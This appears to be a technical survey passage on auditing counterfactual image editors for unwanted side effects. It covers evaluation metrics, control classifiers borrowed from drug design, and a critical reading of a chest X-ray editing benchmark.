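The copying editor passes both the null test and the reverse test perfectly but almost never produces the requested digit. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that the three scores show which editor is best only if one editor clearly wins on all of them. Copying is still a useful baseline because the hue never changes, so its hue error of 1.4 points must come entirely from the evaluator. An auditor should therefore not read much into an off-target change of that size.

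Repeating the null edit makes small losses visible. After ten rounds, the autoencoder's distance from the original had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, nearly the distance of a fresh picture. A user who makes ten successive edits could lose most of the original in the same way, even if each edit looks faithful.

The experiment also shows that a few exceptions in the training data can greatly reduce hue error. When each digit came in its own narrow range of hues, one autoencoder's hue error after digit edits was 14.2 points, compared with 1.5 when the training hues were random. Giving 1% of the training digits a random hue reduced the error to 3.9. Another autoencoder's error fell only from 10.7 to 8.5, and its results varied widely between training runs.

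Null edits are harder to define for a guided diffusion model. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves composition out of its evaluation, calling it ill-defined under classifier-free guidance. One difficulty is that "no change" could mean switching guidance off, or leaving it on and requesting the labels the picture already has. With guidance on, the model may still exaggerate the attributes those labels describe. An auditor can measure that exaggeration by running the null edit at the same guidance weight as the real edits.

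Reverse edits can also mislead. If an editor removes a pair of sunglasses and then puts sunglasses back, it may have no information about the original frames. Failing the test is not a fault in that case, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that people seldom know whether a real change is reversible. Passing can be just as uninformative. In the linear model of the previous section, with $\rho = 0.5$, an edit that raises the score by 1 changes the target by 0.8 and the off-target attribute by 0.4. The opposite edit changes them by −0.8 and −0.4, which restores the original exactly. Null and reverse edits are good at detecting lost detail, but they can miss edits that consistently change an off-target attribute along with the target.

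Another test checks whether the result depends on how the edits are applied. Monteiro and colleagues show that edits to single attributes should give the same picture in either order, and *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests comparing edits made one by one with the same edits made all at once. If adding glasses and then a smile gives a different face from adding the smile first, at least one of the edits is changing more than it should.

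The most direct way to check for entanglement is to measure an attribute that no correct edit should change. Hvilshøj and colleagues use FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset designed to include one. Its images are handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels, and only a few coloured pixels in the top left corner depend on the label. A correct edit changes those pixels and leaves the digit alone. One generative method did this, while two gradient-based methods also altered the digits. In real images, the lettering on an X-ray or the background behind a face can serve the same purpose. Changes to such an attribute suggest general damage to the image or an unstable evaluator, and either would cast doubt on the other measurements.

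These checks mean little unless the editors achieve the same change in the target. On celebrity faces, Monteiro and colleagues varied how much information from the original one editor kept. Keeping all of it gave a null-edit distance of 3.7 and an F1 score of 0.85 for smiling, where F1 combines the classifier's missed smiles and false alarms. Keeping only part gave 20.9 and 0.93. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) reports the same trade-off in a rival method, DiVE. DiVE had been reported to preserve a person's identity in 97.3% of smile edits, but when Jeanneret and colleagues re-ran it, only 44.6% of its edits changed the classifier's decision. With more optimisation steps, the success rate rose to 92.0% and identity preservation fell to 73.4%. The published 97.3% covered only the successful edits, which were probably the easier ones.

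### One set of scores, several measures

Once the attributes and controls are in place, the experimenter has to reduce the classifier scores to a single number. The table below gives invented probabilities before and after each of four edits.

| Edit | Guiding model: smile | Evaluator: smile | Evaluator: open mouth | Evaluator: make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1, add smile | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.70 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.55 |
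| Face 2, add smile | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.45 |
| Face 3, remove smile | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.90 → 0.30 | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.55 → 0.45 |
| Face 4, remove smile | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.80 → 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.55 |

The survey *GAN-based Facial Attribute Manipulation* (2022) describes the two usual measures for face editing. The target attribute recognition rate is the share of edits to which a classifier assigns the requested label, here 100%. The non-target attribute preservation rate is the share in which an attribute that should stay fixed keeps its label. For make-up, this rate is 50% with a probability cut-off of 0.5.

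The mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) is the average number of labels, including the target, that flip in each picture. Faces 1 and 3 have three flips each and faces 2 and 4 have two, so the MNAC is 2.5. The open mouths count against the editor even though they are a legitimate consequence of smiling. The make-up label flips in faces 1 and 3, where the probability moved by 0.10, but not in faces 2 and 4, where it moved by 0.35, because only the smaller changes crossed the cut-off.

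Hvilshøj and colleagues' Label Variation Score does not use a cut-off. For each attribute, it is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the evaluator's predictions before and after the edit. In the invented example, using natural logarithms, the score is 0.20 for the smile, 0.08 for the open mouth and 0.04 for make-up. It measures how much each attribute changed but not in which direction.

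Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, keep the direction by dividing the change in another classifier's output by the change in the guiding model's:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(x_{\text{after}}) - f_1(x_{\text{before}})}{f_b(x_{\text{after}}) - f_b(x_{\text{before}})}$$

Here $f_b$ is the guiding model and $f_1$ is the other classifier. The relative change is 0.75 for the evaluator's smile score and 0.50 for the open mouth. For make-up, it is about 0.13 in faces 1 and 3 and 0.44 in faces 2 and 4, an average of 0.28. Cohen and colleagues chose this ratio over a correlation because correlations gave false alarms when the other classifier's output changed only slightly.

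To test it, they planted a bias by adding 0.3 times the output of an "arched eyebrows" classifier to the output of a smile classifier, then edited a photograph to lower the combined score. The relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.97, compared with 0.01 for the original smile classifier. In this single example, the eyebrow score moved almost as far as the combined score but accounted for only 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the change. Relative change therefore measures the size of a side effect, not how much it contributed to the change in score.

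All of these measures compare the two ends of an edit. Trajectory measures also follow the scores in between.

### A low count can hide what the classifier uses

Jeanneret and colleagues object to treating a low MNAC as a sign of quality. Suppose a smile classifier relies on make-up. An explanation method that exposes this will change make-up along with the smile. A method that edits only the smile will change fewer attributes and get a lower MNAC, but a researcher who chooses it for that reason will learn less about the classifier.

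Their alternative, the correlation difference, compares the changes that a method makes with the correlations in the data. For each edited picture, $\delta_a$ is +1 if attribute $a$ appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 if its label stays the same. If $q$ is the target, $c_{qa}$ the correlation between the two labels in the dataset, and $c^M_{qa}$ the correlation between $\delta_q$ and $\delta_a$ across the edits, then

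$$CD = \sum_a \left|c_{qa} - c^M_{qa}\right|$$

A lower correlation difference is better. In the invented table, $\delta$ for the smile is (1, 1, −1, −1). The open mouth has the same values, so its correlation with the smile is 1. Make-up has (1, 0, −1, 0), so its correlation with the smile is 0.71. Suppose the correlations with smiling in the dataset are 0.6 for an open mouth and 0.4 for make-up. The correlation difference is then 0.4 + 0.31 = 0.71. An editor that changed only the smile would score 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, if we count an attribute that never changes as having zero correlation. Its MNAC would be better (1 against 2.5), but its correlation difference would be worse. The measure also works only with edits in both directions, because if every edit adds a smile, $\delta_q$ is constant and has no correlation with anything.

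The two measures gave different impressions of real editors. Jeanneret and colleagues found that their own method, DiME, changed 3.72 attributes per smile edit, compared with 4.63 for DiVE at a similar success rate. The correlation differences were almost the same, at 2.30 and 2.36. They concluded that MNAC had exaggerated DiME's lead, which is fairly persuasive because it counts against their own method.

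The objection to MNAC is sound when the goal is to explain a classifier, but the correlation difference is also flawed for that purpose, because it treats the correlations in the labels as the right answer and a classifier need not use them. When Cohen and colleagues compared label correlations with relative changes across face classifiers, they found that "male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the labels but showed little relative change between the two classifiers. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" had a weak label correlation but a large relative change. A method that faithfully exposed what these classifiers use would therefore get a poor correlation difference. The measure is better suited to checking a simulation, where the goal is to match the data.

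The earlier counts for DiVE show the conflict between goals more clearly. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021), Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues edited celebrity faces to change a "young" classifier's decision. These methods predate today's diffusion editors, so the figures are only of historical interest.

| Method | Attributes changed per edit | "Non-trivial" explanations |
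|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 3.74 | 5.1% |
| xGEM+ | 6.92 | 18.6% |
| xGEM++ | 6.70 | 34.6% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE, best variant | 4.58 | 51.1% |

Rodríguez and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if it changes the classifier's output but not a separate evaluator's. They want these cases because each one exposes a weakness in the classifier, but someone who had asked for an older face would call them failed edits. By that standard, the best variant of DiVE failed about half the time. Progressive Exaggeration was the worst at finding non-trivial explanations, so it was the best editor in both columns.

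Rodríguez and colleagues also checked whether side effects can be used to measure a classifier's bias. They trained one smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on data without that pattern. When edits added a smile under the biased classifier, the person's apparent gender changed in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the method, which is far below the classifier's measured bias of 75%. Under the unbiased classifier, gender still changed in 7% to 13% of cases, which is above the measured bias of 4%. These remaining changes could come from the generator or from general damage to the picture, and a null edit would help to tell the two apart.

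### Faults in the evaluator

So far we have relied on the evaluator to measure what changed, but the evaluator is also a classifier. If its make-up score partly responds to smiling, a smile edit that changes nothing else will appear to add make-up. If its smile score partly responds to make-up, an edit that adds only make-up will appear to add a smile.

Face evaluators are especially prone to this because many are trained on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation* (2016) reports a correlation of −0.52 between the labels "male" and "no beard", and notes that a classifier can pass such blind spots on to a generator. Some labels are also subjective. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) points out that an edit towards a subjective label reflects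 how the annotators interpreted the word. To separate smiling from the other attributes, that study made smiling equally common among photographs with and without each attribute.

Monteiro and colleagues measured how much balancing the training data improves an evaluator. An evaluator trained on digits with random hues recognised 99.2% of digits and had a hue error of 1.4 points. Training on data in which hue mostly followed the digit gave 90.7% and 6.3 points. Resampling that data to break the link raised recognition to 96.7% and reduced the hue error to 4.1 points. The ranking of the editors hardly changed between evaluators. This suggests that a flawed evaluator may be good enough for choosing between editors, but a hue error of 6.3 points could easily hide the side effect of a good editor.

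A dedicated evaluator for the suspected attribute can detect changes that general measures miss. Kumar and colleagues edited chest X-rays to change the decision of an ordinary classifier, then did the same for a classifier trained to do well even on patients who broke the usual link between sickness and medical devices. The usual measures hardly distinguished the two sets of edits. Structural similarity to the original was 98.2 and 98.4 out of 100, and the average change in the classifier's output was 0.88 and 0.89. But a separate classifier for medical devices changed its output by an average of 0.76 for the ordinary classifier's edits and 0.22 for the other's. In sick patients, the ordinary classifier's edits had removed the device instead of the signs of disease. The device classifier was far from perfect, with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random picture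 with a device above a random one without, so 0.5 is guessing.) Its mistakes might explain a small gap, but they are unlikely to explain one this large.

Classifiers with different names are not necessarily independent. The 40 face classifiers that Cohen and colleagues compared differ only in their final layer, so they share nearly all their features. Cohen and colleagues also describe how two classifiers can agree because they share a flaw. For example, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier may both give lower outputs when the picture shows a beach. They suggest using several classifiers for the same concept, each trained on a different dataset.

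Calibration is a separate matter. An evaluator is well calibrated if, among the pictures to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% really have the attribute. Measures that depend on differences in probability need this. Because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, an overconfident evaluator, with most of its outputs there, will miss changes that another would register. Logits avoid the flattening but have no common scale, so one can divide each change by the typical gap between photographs with and without the attribute. Calibration on ordinary photographs may still fail on edited ones, so people should label a random sample of the edited pictures as well. (Vision-language models can also act as judges, with faults of their own.)

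Another weakness of measures of small change is that they favour tiny adversarial edits. Hvilshøj and colleagues showed this by using three methods to add or remove make-up in images of celebrity faces.

| Method | Edits that changed the classifier's decision | Of those, share confirmed by a second classifier | Size of change in pixels | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 96% | 83% | 147 | 206 |
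| Gradient descent guided by an autoencoder | 81% | 33% | 344 | 484 |
| Generative model | 99% | 90% | 684 | 98 |

The distance in the last column is a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures. Plain gradient descent made the smallest changes and would score best on any pixel-based comparison, but its pictures look much less realistic than the generative model's. The generative method explained a different classifier from the other two methods, so the comparison reflects differences between classifiers as well as between methods.

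The second classifier did not confirm two-thirds of the autoencoder-guided edits. It was less useful against plain gradient descent, where it confirmed 83% of edits that people would find unconvincing. Its results can also depend on technical details. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values of handwritten digits and retrained the second classifier to match, it confirmed 48% of the same gradient-descent edits, down from 73%. The error from relying on one second classifier may therefore be larger than the difference between two editing methods.

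### Control models

Drug design offers a more systematic way to choose the second opinion. Researchers use generators to propose molecules, and they optimise the score of a classifier that predicts activity against a given protein. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) examined what such scores fail to capture. According to *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022), they split the data in half and trained three classifiers of the same type. The guiding model, whose score is optimised, is trained on one half. A model control is trained on the same half with a different random seed, and a data control is trained on the other half.

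The generator is optimised only for the guiding model's score. If the molecules are really becoming more active, the control scores should rise too. If the model control lags behind, the generator may be exploiting quirks of one trained model. A lag in the data control may mean it is exploiting quirks of one half of the data. Across three datasets and three generators, Renz and colleagues found that the guiding score kept rising while the control scores stayed well below it and sometimes fell. They recommended stopping when the control scores stop rising.

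Langevin and colleagues replied that this reading assumes the three classifiers agreed to begin with. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants, and scored these molecules without optimising anything. The classifiers already disagreed on these molecules. Among those with the highest guiding scores, the average difference between the guiding and data-control scores was about 0.3. On one dataset, the best molecules had guiding scores of 0.5 to 0.6 and data-control scores below 0.2. A generator that found more molecules of this kind would produce the same gap without exploiting anything.

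This is the regressional effect of Goodhart's law. This explanation doesn't make the optimised molecules any better, but it places the problem in the classifiers rather than the generator. The classifiers had very little to learn from, since the three datasets contained only 40, 140 and 59 active molecules.

Langevin and colleagues tested whether optimisation itself widened the gap between guiding and control scores. They used held-out molecules to estimate the range of control scores to expect at each guiding score, and the control scores during optimisation stayed within that range. This is a lenient test, because the range was meant to contain 95% of scores, and an average can drop considerably without leaving it. They then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. But they also changed the generators' starting molecules, so better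 agreement may not be the only reason. They acknowledge that generators could still be exploiting biases, and some of their optimised molecules were chemically implausible even when all three classifiers gave them high scores. The review *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design* still lists the exploitation of spurious correlations as a risk.

The design carries over to images if it includes the baseline Langevin and colleagues added. Suppose that unedited photographs with a guiding smile score of 0.9 average 0.75 on the data control. If edited photographs with the same guiding score average 0.74, the editor has done no worse than selecting unedited photographs by score would. An average of 0.5 would mean that the edits contain something that ordinary high-scoring photographs do not. The comparison works only for scores that unedited photographs reach, and optimisation often goes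 beyond them.

All three classifiers can learn a correlation that runs through the whole dataset, so control models of this kind can miss the failure that matters most here. Detecting the correlation requires a fourth classifier, trained on balanced photographs or on data from another source.

| Scores that rise as much as expected | Likely explanation if the others lag |
|---|---|
| Guiding model only | A quirk of that trained model |
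| Guiding model and model control | A quirk of the half of the data that they share |
| Guiding model and both controls | An attribute that correlates with the target throughout the dataset |
| All of these and the balanced classifier | The target changed, or every classifier shares an error |

### Do correlations in the data predict the errors?

If unwanted changes followed the correlations between attribute labels, an auditor could check only the attributes most correlated with the edited one. De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens tested this idea in *Exploring Correlated Facial Attributes in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), using three text-guided face editors, ManiCLIP, FFCLIP and DeltaEdit. They worked out which attributes occur together in three face datasets and used attribute classifiers to detect unwanted changes in the edited faces.

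The editors sometimes changed more attributes than the text requested. At other times, depending on the original face, they failed to make the requested change. De Coninck and colleagues had expected these errors to follow the correlations in the datasets, but they found no statistically significant relationship using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures association between yes-or-no variables. They suggested that other factors may contribute.

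This counts against the simplest version of the previous section's account, in which an attribute's correlation with the target predicts how far it will move. Correlations may still matter, because a real relationship can fail to reach significance if there are few attribute pairs or the classifiers are noisy. The relevant correlations may also lie outside the datasets. *ManiCLIP* (2022), for example, trains its editor without real photographs, using random descriptions assembled from CelebA's attribute names and a loss based on CLIP. Correlations in CLIP and in the underlying face generator affect such an editor directly, while those between CelebA's labels could affect it only indirectly.

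Failed edits would weaken the relationship further, because other attributes can't change along with the target if the target doesn't change. A better test would keep only the edits that changed the target by a set amount, and would estimate the correlations from images the generator produced without guidance. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to use label correlations to decide which attributes to measure first, but a low correlation is not a good enough reason to leave an attribute out.

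## A complete audit of a chest X-ray editor

Chest X-rays are a hard test for an image editor because the diseases they show tend to occur together. In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou audited four editors on a single task, adding fluid around the lungs, and tracked 14 other findings. One editor, guided only by a classifier's score for the fluid, raised that score steadily, but it changed the scores for other findings more than twice as much as an editor also designed to keep those scores constant. The same classifier guided both editors and measured their results, which makes the comparison weaker evidence than it first seems.

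### The edit and the findings that should stay fixed

A pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid in the thin space between a lung and the chest wall. On an upright X-ray, the fluid appears as a white area at the bottom, where it settles. People with heart failure often have an effusion, an enlarged heart and fluid inside the lungs at the same time, and a large effusion can collapse part of a lung. Zhou's benchmark, CIB-Med-1, still counts a collapse as a side effect because its goal is control rather than simulation.

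| Group | Findings that should not change |
|---|---|
| Lung tissue | Edema (fluid inside the lung), atelectasis (collapsed lung), consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus), pneumonia, lung opacity (any unusually white area) |
| Heart and centre of the chest | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart), enlarged cardiomediastinum (a wide central shadow) |
| Lining of the lung | Pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural thickening, other pleural abnormalities |
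| Chronic disease | Fibrosis (scarring), emphysema (damaged air sacs) |
| Artefacts | Support devices, fracture |

The last group, which includes broken ribs and pacemakers, has little to do with fluid, so a change in its scores suggests that the editor is damaging the picture generally.

A frozen classifier, the evaluator, scores every image. Zhou converts the evaluator's effusion logit into a calibrated probability using isotonic regression, which fits the never-decreasing curve that best matches a set of labelled X-rays. Zhou converts the other 14 logits with the logistic function and does not calibrate them, so a change of 0.1 in the edema score may mean something different from a change of 0.1 in the fracture score.

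Zhou picked 240 anchor images from 5,000 held-out X-rays. All had an effusion probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which left room for it to rise, and they included patients with and without other findings. Zhou ran each editor on each anchor with five random seeds, giving 1,200 runs, or trajectories, per editor. Each trajectory had 20 edits, each applied to the previous output, for a total of 24,000 edited images per editor.

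All four editors use Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Unconstrained guidance follows the gradient of the evaluator's effusion logit. Constrained guidance follows the same gradient but counteracts changes in other findings. The prompt-based editor uses a text prompt describing a larger effusion. InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions, is given the X-ray and asked for more fluid.

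### Measuring a whole trajectory

Two measures describe the target. Trend correlation is the Spearman correlation between the step number and the effusion probability $p$, which compares only their rank order. It equals 1 if the probability rises at every step. The inversion rate is the share of steps at which the probability falls:

$$\text{inversion rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\left[p(x^{t+1}) < p(x^{t})\right]$$

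Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $x^0$ is the anchor image and $T = 20$. For each off-target finding $k$ with score $v_k$, the drift is the average distance from the anchor's score:

$$D_k = \frac{|v_k(x^1) - v_k(x^0)| + |v_k(x^2) - v_k(x^0)| + \dots + |v_k(x^T) - v_k(x^0)|}{T}$$

Zhou summarises the 14 values of $D_k$ by their median and their 90th percentile.

Suppose the edema score climbs steadily to 0.6 above the anchor's by step 10, then returns to its starting value by step 20. Comparing only the first and last images gives a change of zero, whereas $D_k$ is 0.30. A trajectory also shows when the damage begins. In one of Zhou's examples, unconstrained guidance accumulated mild drift only in the later steps, so a user could have stopped earlier. InstructPix2Pix had already moved the effusion score in the wrong direction at the first step.

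Because $D_k$ is an average over steps, it mixes the size of a change with its timing. A score that moves steadily to a distance $d$ from its starting point has a drift of $0.525d$, while one that jumps there at the first step and stays has a drift of $d$. The summaries can also miss the worst finding. With 14 findings, the usual 90th percentile lies between the second and third largest values, so the largest can grow by any amount without affecting either summary.

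### Results for the four editors

| Editor | Trend correlation | Inversion rate | Median drift | 90th-percentile drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained guidance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Constrained guidance | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Prompt-based | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.55 |

The constraint reduced median drift by 57% and 90th-percentile drift by 66%, while trend correlation hardly changed. Sampling error cannot explain the gap in median drift. Zhou resampled the 240 anchors 10,000 times, and the 95% intervals were 0.42 to 0.51 without the constraint and 0.18 to 0.23 with it.

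Trend correlation doesn't measure how much fluid appeared. A probability that rose steadily from 0.30 to only 0.31 over 20 steps would score a perfect 1. One that rose for nine steps and then stayed flat for eleven would score 0.90 and have no inversions, because the inversion rate counts only falls. Flat stretches are likely here, since isotonic regression often maps a range of logits to the same probability. Zhou doesn't report the average rise in effusion for any editor.

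A study of brain scans, *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), does report the equivalent quantity. The task was to enlarge the brain's fluid-filled ventricles to the 95th percentile of volume. One method delivered 82.1% of the requested change and another 46.8%. Two editors could differ this much in the size of their changes and both have a trend correlation of 1.

Nobody can compare the four editors at an equal change in the target without that figure for effusion. If constrained guidance added half as much fluid, for example, some of its advantage would probably disappear. Weaker unconstrained guidance might also have drifted less, and Zhou did not tune the baselines on the benchmark's measures.

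The drift figures also cannot be what the formula describes. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no average of differences between them can exceed 1, yet the table reports 1.30 and 1.55. Even 0.46 would be implausibly large. If a finding's probability changed steadily, that drift would leave it 0.88 away from where it started, which is almost a complete reversal of the diagnosis.

The figures would make more sense as changes in logits, or if they were divided by each finding's usual spread, but the paper doesn't describe either conversion. If they are logits, a drift of 0.46 would raise a finding's probability from 0.50 to 0.61, or from 0.05 to 0.08. The percentage reductions still hold if Zhou multiplied every probability difference by the same number. If the table contains logits, the reductions could be different when measured in probability, because equal changes in logits can produce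 very unequal changes in probability.

It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from the request for more fluid. In *The Drift Kernel*, Seetha Ram and Elavazhagan ran null edits on four models, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and InstructPix2Pix, and found that the pictures still changed. For models whose changes come from added noise, the squared change in the picture grew roughly with the square of the noise strength, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. In CIB-Med-1, such changes could build up over 20 successive edits. Because $D_k$ uses absolute differences, random changes add to it instead of cancelling out. Zhou reports no null edit that would let a reader subtract them.

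### How the constraint works

Ideally, each step would raise the effusion probability as far as possible while keeping the total change in the 14 other scores below a set limit. Solving that problem exactly inside a diffusion model is impractical, so Zhou approximates it by following

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{eff}}(x) - \lambda \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(v_k(x) - v_k(x^0)\big)\, \nabla \ell_k(x)$$

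where $\ell_{\text{eff}}$ and $\ell_k$ are the logits for effusion and finding $k$. The sign function, sgn, is +1 if a finding's score is above the anchor's, −1 if it is below and 0 if they are equal. If the edema score has risen, the term pushes it down, and if it has fallen, the term pushes it up. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of all these pushes.

The weight $w_k$ starts at 1 for every finding. It is larger for a finding already visible in the anchor image, which keeps the edit from exaggerating or erasing existing disease. It is also larger for a finding whose score varies widely among X-rays with a similar amount of fluid, which Zhou treats as a possible sign of a spurious correlation.

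The sign seems to tolerate small random fluctuations less well than a squared penalty does, although Zhou prefers it for the opposite reason. The sign gives the same push for a deviation of 0.001 as for one of 0.5, whereas the push from a squared penalty shrinks as the score approaches its starting value.

As $\lambda$ increased, drift kept falling. Effusion at first progressed about as well as before, then levelled off. Zhou interprets this as a limit of the data and the model's representation, which offer no way to add more fluid without changing something else. The evaluator could also be responsible. If its edema score rises whenever fluid appears, then keeping that score fixed also limits how much fluid the editor can add.

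The constraint can also reduce measured drift without reducing the real side effect. Extending the earlier two-attribute model, let $z_t$ be the fluid around the lung and $z_o$ the edema actually visible in the picture. Suppose each score is partly contaminated by the other attribute, so the effusion score is $z_t + 0.5z_o$ and the edema score is $z_o + 0.5z_t$. Unconstrained guidance moves the picture along $(1, 0.5)$. To hold the edema score still, the constraint has to subtract 0.8 times that score's gradient:

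$$(1, 0.5) - 0.8\,(0.5, 1) = (0.6, -0.3)$$

The measured drift is zero, because the edema score changes by $-0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0$. But the editor has removed half a unit of edema for every unit of fluid it added. Without the constraint, it would have added half a unit of edema, so the constraint has reversed the side effect in a way the evaluator cannot detect.

This example assumes a badly contaminated score, and a real evaluator may be better, but the general problem doesn't depend on the numbers. Constrained guidance uses the evaluator's gradients to limit changes in 14 scores, and low drift in those same scores then improves its benchmark result. The other three editors had no access to those gradients. Some of the fall from 0.46 to 0.20 is therefore due to this advantage, and the published figures don't show how much.

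### Removing one constraint at a time

To find out which parts of the constraint matter, Zhou removed them in turn and measured the drift again.

| Constraint removed | Rise in median drift | Resulting median drift | Rise in 90th-percentile drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | +0.17 | 0.37 | +0.32 |
| Lung opacity | +0.14 | 0.34 | +0.27 |
| Atelectasis | +0.12 | 0.32 | +0.23 |
| Cardiomegaly | +0.07 | 0.27 | +0.12 |
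| Artefacts (group) | +0.04 | 0.24 | +0.18 |
| Fracture | +0.01 | 0.21 | +0.02 |

Removing only the edema constraint raises median drift from 0.20 to 0.37, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement. This is surprising because the median is taken over 14 values, and further drift in edema alone would move it at most to a neighbouring value. Several other scores probably moved as well.

The edema constraint was evidently also limiting changes in other findings, perhaps because the evaluator uses the same features to recognise several of them. Lung opacity overlaps with most of the lung findings by definition. The top three rises also sum to 0.43, well above the 0.26 that the whole constraint achieved, so the constraints' effects partly overlap.

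An audit of 14 findings may therefore include far fewer than 14 independent checks. Removing the artefact group, by contrast, barely changes the median but raises the 90th percentile by 0.18, which fits its role of detecting occasional, larger damage.

### Tests with a planted side effect

Zhou also ran two tests in which the side effect was known in advance. In one, Zhou added an opaque patch to a real X-ray where pleural fluid would not collect, such as the upper part of a lung. As the patch became denser, the measured drift rose and the effusion score stayed roughly the same, so the drift measure responds to an unrelated change as it should.

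Zhou then ran the editors on the patched images. Unconstrained guidance often made the patch denser, while constrained guidance left it mostly unchanged and still raised the effusion score moderately. Zhou concludes that the unconstrained editor was using the patch as a shortcut to a higher effusion score. That is hard to reconcile with the first result, in which a denser patch barely affected the score. The gradient may have produced a more specific change inside the patch that did raise the score. Alternatively, the generator may have treated the patch as disease and extended it while making the lung look sicker, in which case the cause is generator entanglement and not a shortcut in the classifier.

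The other test replaces images with three numbers that stand for fluid, infection and image artefacts. The effusion score is the fluid plus $\rho$ times the infection. With $\rho = 0$, unconstrained editing raised the fluid alone. With a larger $\rho$, it raised the infection too, and constrained editing prevented this until progress on the target levelled off. This agrees with the algebra of the two-attribute model, but the conditions are ideal for the constraint. Each off-target score depends only on its own attribute, so the contamination that could make the constraint backfire cannot occur.

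### What two trainees saw

Two radiology trainees provide the only evidence that does not come from the evaluator. They ordered the images from 30 trajectories per editor by severity, without knowing which editor had made them. Zhou compared their order with the intended one using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of image pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Editor | Agreement ($\tau$) | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order, if no ties |
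|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained guidance | 0.61 | 0.45 to 0.74 | 81% |
| Unconstrained guidance | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.63 | 74% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 65% |

If we treat the two samples as independent, the difference of 0.14 between constrained and unconstrained guidance has an interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.37, so the trainees' rankings are compatible with no benefit from the constraint. The advantage over InstructPix2Pix is clearer, at 0.32 with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.57. These intervals account for variation among trajectories but not among trainees, and two other trainees might disagree with these two.

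The task also didn't measure drift, because the trainees judged whether the disease seemed to progress in the right order, not whether the heart or the lung tissue had stayed the same. Zhou notes that editors with lower drift had higher agreement, but that pattern is based on only three editors. A better check would be to show radiologists the anchor image beside the final image and ask which findings had changed.

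### Does drift follow the correlations in the data?

Zhou measured how strongly each finding's score correlated with the effusion score across the 240 anchors, then compared this with the finding's drift. Edema, lung opacity and atelectasis had strong correlations and drifted most under unconstrained guidance. Cardiomegaly was in between, and fracture and support devices had correlations near zero. The constraint weakened the relationship between correlation and drift. Zhou plots this relationship but gives no coefficient. With 14 points, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and even that threshold is too lenient because the lung findings overlap.

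De Coninck and colleagues found no such relationship for edited faces. Different measurement methods could explain much of the disagreement. De Coninck and colleagues took the correlations from the datasets and the changes from attribute classifiers, whereas Zhou took both from one evaluator's scores. Using the same scores for both can create a relationship by itself.

Suppose a finding is unrelated to effusion in real patients, but its score mistakenly includes half of the effusion score. If the two attributes are normally distributed with equal variance, the rank correlation between the scores will be about 0.43. An edit that adds only fluid and raises the effusion score by 2 will raise this finding's score by 1. For a finding without the error, both the correlation and the drift will be zero. Across many such findings with different amounts of error, drift would rise with correlation even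 though the editor changed only the fluid.

The editors also differ in what guides their edits. Unconstrained guidance follows a classifier's gradient, so any correlated feature the classifier has learned to use affects the edit directly. The face editors do not use an attribute classifier for guidance. *One Model to Edit Them All* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FFCLIP, which maps a text's CLIP embedding into the internal representation of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. DeltaEdit makes a similar link using differences between embeddings. As with ManiCLIP, the correlations in a dataset's labels may affect such edits only indirectly.

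Still, a face generator can learn correlations between attributes. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) measured attributes in 500,000 generated faces. Age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated, partly because older men wear glasses more often in the training photographs. Pose and smiling were almost independent of the other attributes. The same study added glasses without changing age or gender by removing from the edit direction the component it shares with theirs, so a correlation in the generator does not have to cause a side effect.

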